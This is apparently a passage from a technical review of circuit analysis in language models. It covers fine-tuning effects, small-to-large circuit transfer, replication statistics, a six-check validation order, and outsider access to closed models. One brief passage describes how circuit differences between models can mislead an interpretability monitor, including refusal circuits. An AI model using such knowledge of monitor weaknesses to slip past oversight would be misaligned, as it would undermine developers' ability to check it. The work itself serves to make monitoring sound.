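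Fine-tuning seems to change circuits more when it teaches a model something new. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models on maths tasks that the models had initially done badly (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025). The circuits kept most of their nodes, but their edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mostly added components to existing circuits, but those studies used tasks the models could already do.

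*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, the new circuit contained 52% of the original circuit's heads. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it contained 68%. But each circuit included about half of the model's heads, so a large overlap was likely by chance. Random sets of the same sizes would have contained 46% and 51% of the original heads, respectively, so the result for supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above chance.

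Two other studies show what can go wrong for a monitor:

- *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a cybersecurity model of the same architecture. Both classify commands in the scripting language PowerShell by broadly the same route, but the most important late head is number 28 in layer 12 of Llama and number 15 in the same layer of the other model.
- *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) studies how models refuse harmful requests. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on chains of reasoning, its refusal circuit relied mainly on MLP blocks. It resembled the circuit that the same method produced in Llama more than the ones that other methods produced in Gemma.

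Continued training on similar text may disrupt circuits less. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found the same five induction heads in a 124-million-parameter model before and after its training data was switched from one collection of English web text to another. But the second round of training was short, and a switch to code or another language might have changed more.

### From a small model to a large one

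If circuits carried over from small models to large ones, researchers could do the slow work on a model that is cheap to run. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which components of a larger model matter for a task from the scores of a smaller model's components. The method takes four steps:

1. Score every attention head and MLP block in the small model by its estimated effect on the task.
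2. Multiply the list of scores by a table of weights, W, to get a predicted score for every component of the large model. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
3. Run the large model with a blend of activations from a clean and a corrupted prompt:
 activation used = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation
4. Adjust W until the large model's output is close to its output on the clean prompt, with a penalty for high values of m so that W does not simply select every component.

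If m is 0.8 for a head, the head's activation is 80% clean and 20% corrupted. After training W on some tasks, the researchers can use it to predict the large model's circuit for another task without a new search.

The next table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. Each score averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and the transferred score is the best result from up to three ways of choosing the training tasks. The last column, calculated here from the rounded scores, is the transferred circuit's gain over an untrained W divided by the gain from searching the large model directly.

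| Models | Untrained W | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

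Shao and colleagues report higher recovery for most pairs, including 50% for Llama 1B to 8B and 28% to 33% for Qwen, because they divide the transferred score by the direct score without subtracting the baseline. By that measure, recovery in Qwen would be 22% to 25% even with an untrained W.

The success with Llama 1B to 3B is also less impressive than it looks, because the transferred circuits scored about the same in all three Llama pairs, while the direct search did poorly on the 3B model. It scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, no better than an untrained W. Some information does carry over, since shuffling the small model's scores lowered the 3B model's result on multiple-choice questions from 0.48 to 0.27.

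Circuits for the IOI task failed to transfer from GPT-2-small to GPT-2-medium. A direct search in GPT-2-medium scored 1.42, while the transferred circuits scored at most 0.25, the same as an untrained W. Transfer from a larger Llama model to a smaller one, which is the less useful direction, was often easier.

The largest target model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models. Training W also requires running the large model many times with altered activations, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. The method predicts which components matter, but not what they do.

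A description of a circuit's steps may carry over to another model better than the locations of its heads. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they searched for the heads separately in each model. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh found the most important head for recalling facts in layer 4 of the 0.5B model but in layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models.

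*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) proposes that circuits that process the input should carry over between architectures, while circuits for reasoning in late layers probably won't. The evidence is the similarity of the models' representations (CKA), which is 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. But models with similar representations can still have different circuits, so the proposal is a hypothesis to test on circuits themselves.

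### What replication buys

Retraining a model several times limits how rare a circuit can be, but by less than people might expect. Suppose a share q of all possible refits lacks the circuit. If researchers train n refits from randomly drawn seeds, the chance that all of them have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest q that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

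| Refits, all with the circuit | Share that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rows for 5, 9 and 50 refits match the numbers of refits in the studies by Bali and colleagues and by Trott. Even if a circuit appeared in all five refits of GPT-2-small, nearly half of all possible refits could lack it. If all ten of ten refits have the circuit, the upper limit on the share lacking it is 26%, but if one of the ten lacks it, the limit rises to 39%.

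The calculation assumes that the seeds are a random sample and that the search correctly determines whether each refit has the circuit. The result applies only to refits of the same design on the same data. It does not apply to five models from five developers, which are not a random sample and often have similar training text and designs.

Models in one family may not be independent. Gao and Gao found that the five heads that contribute most to reading the labels have the same layer and head numbers in Qwen3 4B and 8B. They cannot tell whether the cause is the initialization, the order of the data or the task. The task alone is an unlikely explanation, because nothing about it favors one head number over another. If the two models had related starting weights, finding the circuit in both would be weaker evidence than finding it in two independently trained models.

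Replication is also not enough to support conclusions about the world, such as those about disease that Bali and colleagues discuss, because every refit can learn the same spurious feature. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain scan mainly for patients they already believe are seriously ill. All 50 refits trained on that hospital's records might treat the scan as a sign of the disease. The circuit would be universal among those models, but it would reflect the hospital's habits rather than biology. Researchers would have to repeat the work with records from other hospitals, then test the proposed cause in patients or in the laboratory.

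### Six checks, in order

The cheaper checks come first, and the later ones mean little if the search is unstable within one model.

| Check | What failure implies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the extraction on resampled examples | The search is too noisy, or several circuits fit equally well | Low with a fast method, even for 100 repeats |
| Change the method | The circuit may depend on one method's settings | Low with fast methods, high with exact measurement |
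| Test on other inputs | The circuit covers only some forms of the task, so the claim should be narrower | Moderate, because people have to design new prompts |
| Compare with matched random parts | Removing any similar parts does the same damage | Low, a few more ablations |
| Retrain from other seeds | The circuit may be an accident of one run, but can still be real in the original model | Very high, a full training run for each refit |
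| Try another family | The circuit may depend on one developer's data, design or training | High, a new search in every model |

For the first check, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average in their experiments was 0.56, so many circuits would fail. A circuit that fails may still be useful if its versions work on each other's inputs, but researchers should not treat its exact list of edges as a finding.

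Changing the method can have an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with seven combinations of settings and compared each with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.09 for choosing a later year and 0.53 for subject-verb agreement, so some findings are much less sensitive to the method than others. An exact measurement could help settle a disagreement between fast methods, but it takes two runs of the model for every edge on every example. The researchers had enough compute to do this only for GPT-2-small.

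The random parts removed for comparison have to come from the same layers as the circuit. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four first-layer heads reduced its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads left it at 85%. Xu then removed the heads with the same numbers from a refit of the model, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these heads. But the random heads in this second test came from the last two layers, so the result could mean that removing any four first-layer heads harms the refit.

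All six retrained models in this study learned the task, but Xu's method picked out heads in the first layer of one model and in the last three of the eight layers in the other five.

A search may fail to find a circuit in another model family because of how the search was done, even if the circuit is there. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in Llama 3.2 3B one at a time, looking for heads that hold back the most recently seen label. No single head changed the model's preference for the right label, measured as a difference in log-probability, by more than 0.12. But removing the 24 highest-ranked heads together changed it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Testing only single heads would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that Llama has no such group.

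The first four checks are enough for describing or monitoring one model. A developer who fine-tunes the model should repeat them on the new version. The last two matter only for claims about the world or about models that nobody has examined directly.

### What outsiders can check on closed models

Users of a closed model can send it prompts and read its answers but can't record or replace its activations, so they can run only part of the check on other inputs. If a developer publishes a circuit that predicts certain mistakes, users can test whether the model makes them, but a different circuit might produce the same mistakes.

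Outsiders can run the first four checks in full only if the developer releases the model's weights or, to keep them private, provides a service through which approved researchers can record and change activations. In either case, researchers would also need the original prompts, the code and its settings, and the scores of all the components, including those the developer left out of the circuit.

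Outsiders need the base model and the checkpoints between training stages to trace a circuit through fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues could link the stronger effect of hints to the reinforcement learning stage because the developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 had published these checkpoints.

Retraining requires the training data and code as well as the weights, and few outsiders could afford it for a frontier model. A developer could instead release several small models trained with the same recipe from different seeds. Outsiders could then measure how often the recipe produces the circuit at that size, but not whether the result holds for the full-sized model. They can also look for the circuit in open models from other families, provided the developer describes what the circuit's parts do and how they connect.
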